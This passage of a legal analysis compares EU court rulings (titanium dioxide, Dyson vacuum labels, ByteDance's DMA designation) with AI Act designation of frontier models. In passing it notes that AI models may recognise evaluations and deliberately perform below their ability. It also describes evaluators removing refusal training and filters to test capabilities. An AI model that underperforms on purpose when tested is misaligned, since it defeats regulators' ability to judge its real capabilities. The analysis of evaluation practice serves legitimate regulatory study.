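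Heinrich and colleagues had measured about 40 milligrams of dust per rat after two years. To convert that weight to volume, the committee used a density of 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre, the standard value for titanium dioxide particles. This gave 9.3 cubic millimetres, or 37% of the macrophages' volume, which the committee rounded to 40%, still below the 60% mark. In the other main inhalation study, by Lee and colleagues (1985), tumours increased only in rats that had accumulated 665 milligrams, a load far above the 60% mark.

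However, particles this small tend to clump together, or agglomerate. A clump has gaps between its particles, so it is less dense than the particles themselves and the same weight of dust takes up more room. The committee's own figures show how much this could matter:

| Share of each clump that is gaps | Density (mg per mm³) | Volume of 40 mg (mm³) | Share of macrophage volume |
|---|---|---|---|
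| None | 4.3 | 9.3 | 37% |
| 25% | 3.2 | 12.4 | 50% |
| 38% | 2.7 | 15.0 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.15 | 18.6 | 74% |

If gaps made up more than about 38% of the clumps' volume, the rats would be past the point at which clearance almost stops. Equal spheres packed tightly at random already leave about 36% of the space empty, so looser clumps could easily exceed 38%.

The committee knew that the particles clumped, because earlier in the same opinion it used clumping to explain why ultrafine and coarser powders settle in similar parts of the lung. But it did not mention clumping when it chose the density for the overload calculation.

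### The first judgment

CWS Powder Coatings and other companies that made, imported, supplied or used titanium dioxide asked the General Court to annul the classification. Five member states and ECHA intervened to support the Commission. On 23 November 2022 the companies won (T-279/20 and joined cases).

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) reports that the committee had used the density of separate particles. It had not taken into account that the tested particles tend to clump, or that clumps are always less dense and therefore fill more of the lungs. This made its conclusion that the overload was acceptable "implausible", the word the courts have used for manifest errors since *AIUFFASS*. The Commission made the same error by adopting the committee's conclusion. By the same logic, if the Commission relied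 on the work of the scientific panel or an appointed evaluator to designate a model, any mistake in that work would become the Commission's own.

The General Court annulled the classification on a second ground. EU law allows the Commission to classify a substance as a carcinogen only if it has the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The judges read this as a property the substance has in and of itself. They held that the danger did not meet that test because it came from the size and quantity of the particles in overloaded lungs.

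### Restraint and scrutiny

France and the Commission appealed, and on 6 February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta proposed that they should win. *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025) quotes the main passages of her Opinion. Ćapeta argued that EU chemicals law makes the Commission the final interpreter of uncertain scientific data, and that judges "are not scientists and cannot become scientists". The committee had discussed clumping and still considered the standard density appropriate. In her view, the General Court had therefore disagreed with the result and replaced the Commission's assessment with its own, rather than finding a gap in the committee's work.

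Ćapeta accepted that the committee had not clearly explained its choice, but did not think a poor explanation proved it had ignored the point. The judges could still have annulled the classification if the choice had been "scientifically impossible". She also criticised the General Court for treating one study as decisive, because the law requires the committee to weigh all the evidence together. Bergeson & Campbell reported that she wanted the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and send the case back for a ruling on the companies' remaining arguments.

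There is a good case for this kind of restraint. Judges see the science through the parties' arguments, and a well-funded company can search hundreds of pages for a weak step. The judges may not be able to tell whether a toxicologist would have considered that step a problem. Weimer and Morvillo's *Out of balance* had already argued after the 2022 judgment that the General Court had gone too far. It traced the problem to the case law since *Pfizer* and objected that the EU courts are not a "super-expert".

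The consumer group foodwatch alleged that industry had refused for years to give ECHA adequate information about the ultrafine forms of titanium dioxide. If so, companies could withhold data and later win in court because the regulator's assessment was incomplete. The same could happen with AI, since a provider knows what its training data contained and the Commission may not.

The industry objected that Ćapeta's test would leave courts almost nothing to review. Kila, of the law firm Fieldfisher, pointed out that proving a scientific choice impossible is extremely hard. An authority could also know about a problem, fail to explain why it did not matter, and still have its decision upheld. Mayer Brown (2025), which represented the titanium dioxide manufacturers, argued that the Commission and the committee would no longer be held accountable for basic scientific errors.

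Both firms speak for industry, but their argument is strong in this case. It takes no expertise to understand that a heap of grains takes up more room than a solid block of the same weight. If judges could not ask why the committee had disregarded that, it is hard to see which scientific mistakes they could correct.

### The distinction that decided the appeal

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025 (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P). It accepted one of Ćapeta's main points, that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density value was appropriate, because doing so required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025).

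The annulment was still right. An authority with broad discretion must be able to show the courts that it used that discretion by considering all the relevant factors. In the passages that Kila quotes, the Court of Justice found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had taken clumping into account when it adopted the standard density. Scientific uncertainty about the density of the clumps did not excuse the committee from considering clumping, or prevent the judges from checking whether it had. The precautionary principle lets an authority act on incomplete science, but the authority must still take into account what it already knows.

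The Court of Justice therefore corrected the General Court's reasoning but kept the result, which lawyers call a substitution of grounds. It ruled that the General Court was wrong to judge the choice of density, but right to hold that the committee had not considered every relevant factor in calculating the overload (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*).

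France and the Commission also lost on whether one piece of evidence could be decisive. A committee that weighs all the evidence together can still give some of it more weight, and the wording of the opinion showed that the overload calculation had played a decisive role in the committee's acceptance of the Heinrich study. The committee's caution about the calculation did not save the classification. ECHA had noted that Morrow's concept might not be generally accepted, and had added a separate argument that some coal miners had carried dust loads that rats reach only when badly overloaded. A court could likewise treat a benchmark as decisive even if the Commission had called it only one indicator among several.

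The annulment the companies won did not take effect immediately. Under Article 60 of the Court's Statute, the annulment of a regulation takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal. The transition period for the new labels had ended on 1 October 2021, so the classification applied for almost four years. The designation of a single AI model is a decision, not a regulation, so if the General Court annulled it, the annulment would normally take effect at once, even if the Commission appealed.

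### Bailleux's criticism

Bailleux, a legal scholar, welcomes the result but thinks the Court of Justice relied on an artificial distinction to reach it. On Bailleux's reading, the General Court held only that the committee could not presume the standard density when the particles were known to clump, and did not decide which density was right. The Court of Justice, on this reading, held essentially the same thing three years later.

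Commentators disagree about this. Altius' *Titanium dioxide* (2025) reports that the General Court had specified the density the committee should have used. The 2022 summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union mostly supports Bailleux, because it lists what the committee left out and gives no correct value. Still, the General Court came close to rejecting the standard value when it called that value always too high for clumps and the conclusion drawn from it implausible.

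Bailleux's deeper objection applies whichever reading is right. Judges cannot say that the committee should have considered clumping unless they accept that clumping affects lung overload, which is a scientific judgment. The Court of Justice therefore did review the substance of the assessment, while describing this as a check on whether the committee had used its discretion. Altius, which approves of the judgment, says the courts' task is to find errors without supplying the right answer, but similarly acknowledges that finding an error often means engaging with the considerations that determine that answer.

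Bailleux would prefer the courts to admit that they review scientific reasoning for manifest errors, and to define such an error as one that defies logic or departs from mainstream scientific opinion. The density error would meet this definition, because it was settled that clumps take up more room and widely accepted that overload affects the reliability of such a study. Where scientists disagree, Bailleux would have the courts leave the decision to the experts.

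This account of what the judges did is persuasive, but the distinction still has a practical effect after the case ends. An authority must comply with the reasons for an annulment as well as the result. If the General Court had been entitled to reject the standard density, the committee could not have used it again for this study. Since the fault was an omission, the committee could reconsider and perhaps keep the standard value if it had a good reason, such as evidence that the clumps break up inside the macrophages. The Court of Justice left it to toxicologists to decide whether they do.

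### Leaked test questions

An AI evaluation would have the same kind of gap if the evaluators accepted a benchmark score without checking whether the test questions had leaked into the model's training data, a problem known as contamination.

Suppose the Commission designates a model mainly because it solves 83% of 400 programming problems, against 84% for the leading model. The provider then discovers that 100 of the problems had been online, with solutions, before it collected its training data. Its model solves 97 of those 100, but only 235 of the other 300, or 78%. The leading model solves 84% of both groups, so the gap on the problems that had not leaked is almost six points instead of one.

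In the General Court, the provider would do better to argue that the Commission had not considered contamination at all than that it should have used a different benchmark with unpublished questions. The second argument would ask the judges to choose between two tests, and the Court of Justice told them to leave that kind of decision to the authority. For the first, the provider would need to show that contamination was relevant, that the Commission's conclusion depended on the affected score, and that the decision did not address the problem. It would not need to prove that its model's true score was 78%, or that a six-point gap is too large for the models to "match".

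The comparison with titanium dioxide is imperfect because the committee compared the rats' lungs with a fixed threshold, whereas the AI Act compares one model with others. If the leading model had memorised the same 100 problems, both scores would be too high and the gap between them might hardly change. The provider therefore has to show that the leak helped its own model more than it helped the leading models. If it shows only that the questions were online, the Commission can answer that every laboratory collects data from the same internet.

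A provider might also draw on the second ground of the 2022 judgment, arguing that a capability belongs to the model only if the model has it "in and of itself", not if it appears only when evaluators add a search engine or a program for running code. The Court of Justice did not rule on the General Court's narrow reading of "intrinsic property", because the first ground was enough to justify annulment. The argument would in any case be difficult under the AI Act, which does not use that phrase and whose Annex XIII lists the tools a model can use among the criteria for designation.

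### Restating a disagreement as an omission

A lawyer can present almost any complaint about method as an omission. Suppose a provider thinks the Commission should have tested its model on week-long software projects instead of short puzzles. It can argue that the Commission "failed to consider" that puzzles do not measure planning. If that were enough to annul the finding, the General Court would soon be choosing benchmarks again.

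The facts of the titanium dioxide case suggest some limits to its reach. Clumping was a physical property of the powder the rats had inhaled, and the committee had recorded it. It could only increase the overload, and it affected a figure that the committee compared with a known threshold. The provider's preference for long projects, however, reflects an opinion about which abilities matter most, and competent evaluators can disagree about that.

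One way to tell an ignored source of error from a dispute about method is to ask whether evaluators who prefer different benchmarks would still agree that someone had to check the point. They would almost certainly agree about leaked questions. They would also agree if the Commission had given the provider's model ten attempts at each problem and the leading models only one, since that comparison is unfair. But if every model had ten attempts and the provider thinks one would be more realistic, the dispute is about method. Some complaints will fall in between. If a model's score drops sharply when the evaluators reword the instructions, the provider can call this an ignored source of error, while the Commission can say that it had to choose some wording.

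The Commission could also try to exploit the distinction by adding a standard paragraph to every decision saying it has considered contamination. The Court of Justice's reasoning makes that risky. The committee's opinion mentioned clumping, but not in connection with the calculation where it mattered. A general statement at the front of a designation would have the same weakness if the Commission then used the programming score without saying whether anyone had checked for contamination.

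A specific reason in the right place would be much harder to attack. Suppose the Commission wrote that its evaluators had checked a random sample of 50 of the 400 problems and found no leaks. The provider could no longer say that the Commission had ignored the issue and would have to attack the check itself. Calling for a larger sample would sound like a disagreement about method. But if 100 of the 400 problems had been online, a random sample of 50 should have contained about a dozen of them. Finding none would mean that the search had missed them or that the sample was not random. The provider could then argue, without relying on an omission, that the Commission had its facts wrong and that its evidence lacked the reliability *Tetra Laval* requires.

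## Dyson: a test method that did not reflect normal use

The committee in the titanium dioxide case might have kept its density value if it had given a good reason. A provider would gain more by showing that the law ruled out the Commission's test, because the Commission could not then justify the test with any explanation. Dyson, the British maker of bagless vacuum cleaners, won on that basis in 2018, after a five-year dispute over EU energy labels.

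### The empty bag

From September 2014, mains-powered vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry a label grading their energy efficiency. The Commission had set out the details in a delegated regulation of May 2013, under a 2010 directive on energy labelling. The grade depended on how much electricity a machine used and how much dust it picked up. Laboratories measured both with a dust container that was empty at the start of the test.

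In *Dyson and Others v Commission*, an Opinion from a later stage of the dispute, Ćapeta (2023) explained why Dyson objected to the test. In a bagged machine, air escapes through the pores of the bag, and as dust clogs them, the machine loses airflow and suction. Dyson's cyclonic machines spin the dust out of the air and have no bag to clog, and nobody in the case disputed that they work as well full as empty. Dyson therefore complained that the test graded competitors' machines at their best, before the bag began to fill, not that it underrated Dyson's own products.

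### Dyson's first defeat

Dyson sued in October 2013. It argued mainly that the Commission had exceeded its powers, because the directive called for information on energy consumption "during use" and people do not normally vacuum with an empty bag.

The Commission replied that no reliable, accurate and reproducible test with a loaded container existed yet. Cenelec, the European standards body for electrical goods, had published a loaded-container test, but the Commission said that laboratories had not checked it through round-robin testing, in which several of them repeat a test on the same sample and compare results. The empty-container test had passed such a check. The Commission added that it could not wait for a perfect method, since some manufacturer would always complain that existing tests overlooked its latest invention.

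The EU General Court dismissed Dyson's case in *Dyson v Commission* (2015). The judges treated Dyson's argument as an allegation of manifest error and held that the Commission could prefer the test it considered reproducible. They thought Dyson had relied on a single laboratory's results. On the phrase "during use", they remarked that one can hardly test a vacuum cleaner's cleaning performance without using it, even if only for the first time.

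### A limit on the Commission's power

Dyson appealed and won. In its *Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber) of 11 May 2017* (2017), case C-44/16 P, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Court had answered the wrong question. Whether the Commission has stayed within its powers is a separate point of law from how much discretion a law gives it, and has a different standard of review. The courts must establish the limits of the Commission's power before they defer to any choice it makes within them.

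The Court of Justice held that the directive was meant to help people choose machines that consume less energy in use. Information about energy consumption during use was therefore an "essential element" of the directive, meaning a political choice that only the legislators can make and that the Commission cannot change when it fills in the details. The Court interpreted "during use" as actual conditions of use. The Commission therefore had to measure performance "in conditions as close as possible to actual conditions of use", with the container filled to a certain level, while taking into account the scientific validity of the results and the accuracy of the information given to buyers.

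The General Court had also mishandled the evidence on reproducibility. Dyson had referred to tests in several laboratories and submitted a report from an accredited laboratory. The General Court had not explained why only round-robin testing could establish reproducibility. Whether the loaded test was reproducible was a question of fact, so the Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court.

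The General Court of the European Union did not answer that question in *Dyson v Commission* (2018), case T-544/13 RENV. It read the appeal ruling as requiring the test to use a partly full container and a scientifically valid method. The Commission's test failed the first requirement, so the court did not need to consider the second. If no valid test with a partly full container existed, the Commission could have proposed amending the directive. The court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test method.

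If the lack of a good test were a defence, the Commission could ignore any legal requirement that was hard to measure. The ruling was still demanding in practice. According to Ćapeta, the Commission later said at a hearing that an amendment would have taken a long time and left the labels out of step with the EU's rules on product design.

### What Dyson gained

The Commission did not appeal, and it announced that the annulment had taken effect on 18 January 2019, with retroactive force (European Commission, 2019). By then the labels had been in use for more than four years. Dyson had also tried to make a competitor disclose on its labels that the results came from tests with an empty bag, but the Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 (C-632/16) that nobody could add information about test conditions to the EU label.

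Dyson then claimed €176.1 million for the losses it said the unlawful regulation had caused, or €127.1 million if the court compared its actual position with the one it would have had under a loaded test. A breach of EU law is enough for annulment, but to win damages a company must also prove that the breach was "sufficiently serious" and directly caused it a loss. A breach is not sufficiently serious if an authority exercising ordinary care could have made the same mistake.

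In *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), the General Court of the European Union rejected the claim after examining the technical problem that the 2018 judgment had not addressed. Cenelec's test ended when the machine indicated that its container was full, when the pressure inside had fallen by 40%, or when the machine had received 100 grams of dust per litre of usable capacity. Different machines could therefore stop at different levels of filling. The test could show how one machine's performance declined, but it was less suitable for comparing models, which was the purpose of the label. The court found that the Commission had legitimate doubts about the test and that its breach was excusable.

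Ćapeta disagreed when Dyson appealed. She thought the Commission could choose between different tests with a loaded bag or adopt no test, but could not choose the empty-bag test, which it knew would mislead buyers. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2024). It held that breaking a rule that leaves no discretion is not automatically a sufficiently serious breach, because the rule may have been hard to interpret. Ćapeta had accepted that principle but thought this rule was clear enough.

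An AI provider would probably face a similar outcome and have to bear the cost of complying with a designation even if the General Court later annulled it. The AI Act's wording on test methods is also less precise than "during use", so the courts would more easily excuse the Commission for misinterpreting it.

The damages litigation also left some doubt about the 2018 ruling. In 2021 the General Court read the appeal judgment as requiring a balance between realistic test conditions and scientific validity, although in 2018 the same court had treated them as separate requirements. If the balancing approach is right, the Commission has a better chance of defending an unrealistic test by proving that the realistic alternatives are unreliable.

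### What "appropriate" methods must measure

Article 51(1)(a) of the AI Act requires an evaluation of high-impact capabilities to use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Relying on Dyson, a provider would argue that a method outside this description breaches the Act, and that the judges should therefore decide the point themselves instead of looking only for a manifest error. The rule about essential elements concerns delegated acts and would apply most directly if the Commission adopted benchmarks in one, but a decision about a single model must also comply with the Act. The cases brought by Meta and TikTok concern the separate question of which kind of legal act must contain the method.

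"Appropriate" is much vaguer than "during use", which makes things harder for the provider. It suggests that the Commission may choose between competent methods. But a method has to be appropriate for a purpose, and under Article 3(64) that purpose is to find out whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The judges would most likely decide what the evaluators must measure and leave the Commission to decide how. A test that measured something else would then be unlawful, however carefully the evaluators ran it.

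#### Very high spending

A model often does better with more computing power per answer, for example by making many attempts and choosing the best. Suppose that at a normal cost of $0.50 per problem, the leading model solves 80% of a set of programming problems and the provider's model solves 60%. At $500 per problem, they solve 94% and 92% respectively. Both tests treat the models equally, but the gap is 20 percentage points in the first and two in the second.

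The provider would say that the expensive test is like testing a vacuum cleaner with an empty bag, because it measures peak performance that people rarely see. Almost no customer pays a thousand times the normal price. The provider could add that the gap closed partly because both models solved most of the problems.

The Commission has a strong reply. The Act refers to capabilities, meaning what a model can do, and Articles 3(64) and 51 contain no equivalent of "during use". The purpose of the law, which counted against the Commission in Dyson, would help it here. An energy label informs consumers about normal use, whereas the systemic-risk class exists because the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. Someone planning a cyberattack on a bank might consider spending $500 per problem worthwhile. Annex XIII also refers to a model's autonomy and tools, so the legislators evidently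 expected evaluators to do more than ask simple questions.

Another reason to test a model hard is that AI models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and may perform below their ability in it, so an ordinary test could understate what they can do. The Commission had a similar concern about vacuum cleaners when it asked Cenelec in 2004 to develop test methods. According to the 2021 judgment, it wanted to be sure that manufacturers could not program the machines to recognise a test and react to it.

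The Commission should win this argument in principle, and the courts are unlikely to read a requirement of normal use into Article 51. The provider has a better textual argument based on the words "match" and "recorded". If the only recorded scores for the leading models come from tests run at $0.50 per problem, the Commission cannot compare them with a score that the provider's model achieved at $500 per problem.

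#### Special scaffolding

Scaffolding is software that evaluators build around a model to break a task into steps, run code, check results and try again. Because Annex XIII mentions tools, a provider cannot object to all scaffolding, but it can object if the scaffolding, rather than the model, solves the hard parts of the task. For example, if the software sends the hardest steps to a competitor's more advanced model, the final score is weak evidence of what the model under test can do.

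Evaluators can check how much of the performance comes from the scaffolding by putting a much weaker model into it. If the weaker model scores 75% and the provider's model 78%, most of the performance probably comes from the scaffolding. If the weaker model scores 20%, the provider's model clearly contributes a great deal. A provider that ran this comparison could argue that the Commission had measured the wrong thing. That argument is closer to Dyson's than a complaint that customers use simpler scaffolding would be.

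#### Safeguards removed

Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters that block certain questions or answers. Evaluators may remove these safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. Such a test is realistic even by the standard in Dyson if anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because users can then remove the safeguards themselves.

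The provider has a stronger argument if it keeps the weights private and offers the model only through its own servers, because it could then say that nobody outside the company will ever use the unprotected version. The Commission would answer that a safeguard restricts access to a capability without removing it, and that users may get around the safeguard or someone may steal the weights. The Commission's answer is more convincing because Article 3(64) is about capabilities.

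How the evaluators remove the safeguards could still matter. If they retrain the model to stop refusing, using material that includes thousands of expert answers about virology, they may also teach it things it did not know. The score would then partly measure a model the provider never released. The provider and the Commission could both cite Annex XIII on this point, because it covers both the tasks a model can do without additional training and its adaptability to new ones. The Commission would be safest using retraining material that contains no relevant expertise and checking that the model's scores on harmless questions in the same field have not risen.

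#### Reproducibility

In Dyson, the Commission defended the simpler test because laboratories could reproduce it. With AI models, the test of maximum performance is usually the more complicated one, and its result depends on how skilfully the evaluators build the scaffolding. A provider could therefore use the Commission's argument from Dyson against it and ask whether other laboratories had obtained the same score.

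Suppose one team gets 90% from a model and another gets 70%. The Commission could fairly treat the higher score as the better guide to what the model can do, because the second team may have built worse software. But that holds only if the 90% is genuine. Another laboratory should be able to get about the same result using the same version of the model and the first team's software, settings and budget.

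## ByteDance: rebutting a presumption based on numbers

If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Commission can presume from that figure that it has frontier capabilities and leave the provider to produce evidence that it does not. The provider then has no Commission test to challenge. The EU courts have not ruled on such a case, but they have ruled on a similar mechanism in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that imposes special duties on the large online platforms it calls gatekeepers. In *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23, 2024), the General Court of the European Union rejected a challenge by TikTok's owner to its designation as a gatekeeper.

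The DMA defines a gatekeeper by three requirements, none of which contains a number, and then presumes each of them from numerical thresholds:

| Requirement | Threshold for the presumption | ByteDance's position |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states | Market value above €75 billion, turnover below €7.5 billion, service in every member state |
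| An important gateway for businesses to reach consumers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | 125 million end users and more than 10,000 business users in 2022 |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years | Met from 2020 to 2022 |

ByteDance accepted in court that it had passed the thresholds, but relied on Article 3(5), which lets a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it exceptionally does not satisfy the requirements. The Commission may reject the arguments at once if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, and may open a market investigation if they do. ByteDance submitted its arguments on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it on 5 September without an investigation.

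### TikTok's arguments

ByteDance argued that its impact on the EU market was small. TikTok's EU revenue was under 5% of the group's worldwide revenue, and the group's market value came mainly from China. The General Court answered that turnover and market value are alternative thresholds, and that ByteDance could spend money made in China on expanding in Europe. If cultural or regulatory barriers prevented that, ByteDance had to prove it, and TikTok's rapid growth in Europe suggested that they did not.

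On the gateway requirement, ByteDance relied heavily on multi-homing, which means using several competing services. About 82% of TikTok's users also used Instagram and 77% used Facebook, while only 48% of Instagram's users and 38% of Facebook's used TikTok. ByteDance argued that this imbalance suggested TikTok did not lock its users in. The court thought the imbalance could instead be due to Facebook and Instagram being older and larger.

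The arithmetic supports the court. If 77% of TikTok's 125 million users were also on Facebook, about 96 million people used both. Facebook was roughly twice TikTok's size, so those people were 38% to 39% of its users, almost exactly ByteDance's figure. Most of the imbalance therefore comes from the platforms' relative sizes. ByteDance's data also covered only which services people used, not how long they spent on them. ByteDance did not dispute the Commission's finding that people spent more time on TikTok than on other networks.

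ByteDance also pointed out that TikTok was smaller than its main competitors, and compared itself with Microsoft. Microsoft's search engine Bing and its browser Edge had passed the thresholds too, but the Commission eventually decided not to designate either. But Microsoft had shown that Bing had 3.6% of all search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge was ten times smaller than Chrome. TikTok, by contrast, had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram within about four years.

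Two other arguments failed for lack of evidence. ByteDance said that it had no ecosystem of connected services like Meta's, but it never described its services or how they related to each other, although it was in the best position to do so. Its figures showing that businesses engaged little with TikTok covered only users that had formally registered as businesses. TikTok had introduced that option in 2022, in a limited number of countries, and many businesses used the platform without registering as businesses.

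ByteDance argued that its position was not entrenched because Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, which had grown at its expense. The court noted that TikTok had kept growing despite this. It added that the DMA is mainly meant to let companies that are not gatekeepers compete, so competition from Meta and Alphabet, which are both gatekeepers, did not show that TikTok's position was open to challenge.

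The court also upheld the Commission's refusal to consider ByteDance's more general complaints, such as that designation would impose heavy costs on a challenger, because they did not relate to any of the thresholds. An AI company that says it is too small to bear the duties in Article 55 should expect a similar answer. Microsoft's figures are a better model for a provider, because they showed that its services were very far behind the leaders.

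### Errors that made no difference

The Commission made at least four errors in the decision, but none of them changed the outcome. It dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover as irrelevant, although low turnover can count in combination with other evidence. It also dismissed advertising revenue, although businesses commonly use advertising to reach TikTok's users. It read ByteDance's argument about ecosystems too narrowly. Finally, it breached the company's right to be heard by finding that ByteDance had an ecosystem without telling it beforehand.

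The General Court asked whether each of the Commission's errors could have affected the outcome. The error about turnover was harmless because low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself, and ByteDance's other arguments about its impact on the market had failed. The error about the advertising evidence made no difference because the Commission had also rejected that evidence on the valid ground that it was unrepresentative. The breach of the right to be heard was harmless because the decision also explained why ByteDance would be a gatekeeper even without an ecosystem.

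The presumption makes such errors less likely to lead to annulment. In *Intel* and the titanium dioxide case, the finding depended on the authority's own analysis, so a serious gap in that analysis was enough to annul it. ByteDance's designation depended on the thresholds, and a flaw in the Commission's answer to an argument mattered only if the argument might otherwise have succeeded. Suppose the Commission rejected benchmark results from the provider of a model above 10^25 operations without considering that the test questions had leaked. Besides proving the error, the provider would have to show that its evidence, properly assessed, could have rebutted the presumption.

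### The standard of proof and the appeal

ByteDance complained that the Commission had asked for "convincing" evidence, when doubts should have been enough to start an investigation. The General Court held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" set a high standard. A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. Requiring a company to disprove them conclusively would be too strict, but the court found that the Commission had not required this. The court also held that arguments need not be numerical, provided they relate directly to the presumptions.

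The designation applied throughout the case, because the court refused ByteDance interim measures on 9 February 2024. ByteDance had dropped some of its arguments to get an expedited procedure, which the court granted. According to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*, the court's reasons for expediting the case included the novelty of the legal issues and the alleged harm to ByteDance's business. Judgment came eight months after ByteDance asked for the faster procedure, which is quick for the General Court but long relative to the life of an AI model.

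ByteDance appealed on 26 September 2024 (Agence Europe, *TikTok goes to Court of Justice of EU*). The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court of Justice's important cases, held a hearing in May 2026 (C-627/24 P). *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* (Crofts, 2026) reports the company's argument that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not prove it wrong.

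On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that the Opinion keeps the "high degree of plausibility" standard and requires arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi would give companies one advantage by requiring the Commission to open a market investigation once their arguments meet the standard, even though the DMA provides that it "may" do so. The Opinion covers only part of the appeal, and the Court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026.

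Schrepel found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one of 1,061 judgments, the ByteDance ruling. Schrepel also argues that the DMA reverses competition law's usual rules on who bears the burden of proof, how much they must prove and when they may submit evidence, but accepts that this follows from the law's design. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the ruling to the AI Act, which is worded differently.

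### The two laws compared

The AI Act's rules on rebuttal closely resemble the DMA's, but several phrases differ:

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| When to argue | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| Quality of the arguments | "sufficiently substantiated" | "sufficiently substantiated" |
| Starting point | "exceptionally, although it meets all the thresholds" | "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement" |
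| Reason for the exception | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| What to demonstrate | The company does not satisfy the underlying requirements | The model does not present systemic risks |
| When arguments fail | They do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | They are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risks |
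| Further investigation | The Commission may open one | None mentioned |

The AI Act leaves out the word "manifestly", which helps the provider because the General Court relied on that word in setting the standard of proof under the DMA. The legislators had the DMA as a model and could have copied the word. The Commission would answer that the AI Act keeps "exceptionally" and is stricter in another way. A company under the DMA needs only enough evidence to obtain an investigation, whereas an AI provider gets one decision and must "demonstrate" its case.

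Both arguments have some force. "Demonstrate" most naturally means that the provider must show it is more likely than not that its model presents no systemic risks. Raising a doubt would not be enough, but the provider would not need to prove this with certainty.

### Capability or risk

The wording also leaves it unclear what the provider may dispute. Under the DMA, a company that meets the thresholds may argue that it lacks the qualities the thresholds are meant to indicate. In Article 52(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, "that requirement" refers to the condition in Article 51(1)(a) that the model has high-impact capabilities. Read literally, the paragraph lets a provider argue that its model is harmless, but not that it lacks those capabilities.

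There are good reasons to reject the literal reading. Article 51(2) only presumes high-impact capabilities, and a presumption that nobody could rebut would in effect be a fixed rule. In *Bytedance*, the General Court refused to read a recital in a way that would have made one of the DMA's presumptions irrebuttable, although the DMA expressly provided a right of rebuttal. Recital 111 of the AI Act treats compute as an approximation of capability. Recital 112 says that a model above the threshold should be presumed to have systemic risk, and that its provider should be able to show otherwise when it notifies the model. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present it.

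The Commission accepted this last argument in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Under the guidelines, a provider may show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that it does not match the most advanced models. The Commission describes the guidelines as not legally binding, so the courts may interpret Article 52 differently. But the Commission also says the guidelines will guide enforcement, and after *D & A Pharma*, where the medicines agency lost because it had not followed its own guidelines, it would find it hard to argue that a provider could not dispute its model's capability.

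A dispute is more likely over models that are highly capable but, according to their providers, safe. The guidelines do not entirely rule out arguing that a capable model is safe, but they exclude safeguards as a reason for taking a model out of the class. The provider could object that Article 52(2) contains no such exclusion, and that training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its "specific characteristics". The Commission has the better argument. Article 55 requires providers of models in the class to reduce systemic risks, and if doing so took a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have to maintain the safeguards.

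A decision to remove dangerous material before training is harder to classify. A model that has never seen detailed virology may be unable to help with it, while a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge. A provider that removed the material could present its choice as evidence of lower capability, which the guidelines accept. That might not be enough to rebut the presumption if the model still matched the leading models in most other fields.

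### What the guidelines accept as evidence

The European Commission asks providers for the benchmark results their model has achieved, or forecasts of them. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, which predicts a large model's performance from the results of smaller training runs. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to submit other information that bears on capability:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
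- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it is expected to use and its context length, meaning how much material it can take in at once

The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, including how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations can therefore rebut the presumption more easily than one whose model used 10^26, just as it counted against ByteDance that TikTok had almost three times the required number of users. Technology's Legal Edge says the criteria are qualitative and leave the Commission broad leeway over which models count as the most advanced.

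The guidelines also restore "manifestly", a word in the DMA that the legislators left out of the AI Act. The Commission will ask whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of high-impact capabilities into question. A provider could argue that guidelines cannot add a condition that the Act omits. It might do better to accept the test, because the DMA uses "manifestly call into question" to describe what a company must show to get an investigation, which may be less than full proof. Under the guidelines, a provider that meets the test can apparently leave the class without any further stage.

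Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission will send the provider a draft decision, let it comment and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the model again. The Commission does not appear to have replaced the guidelines by early December 2026.

#### Arguing before the model exists

A provider may have to argue against the presumption before it has finished training. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main training run and notify the Commission of the model then if the estimate is above the threshold. They must submit any arguments with the notification, so they may have only forecasts to offer.

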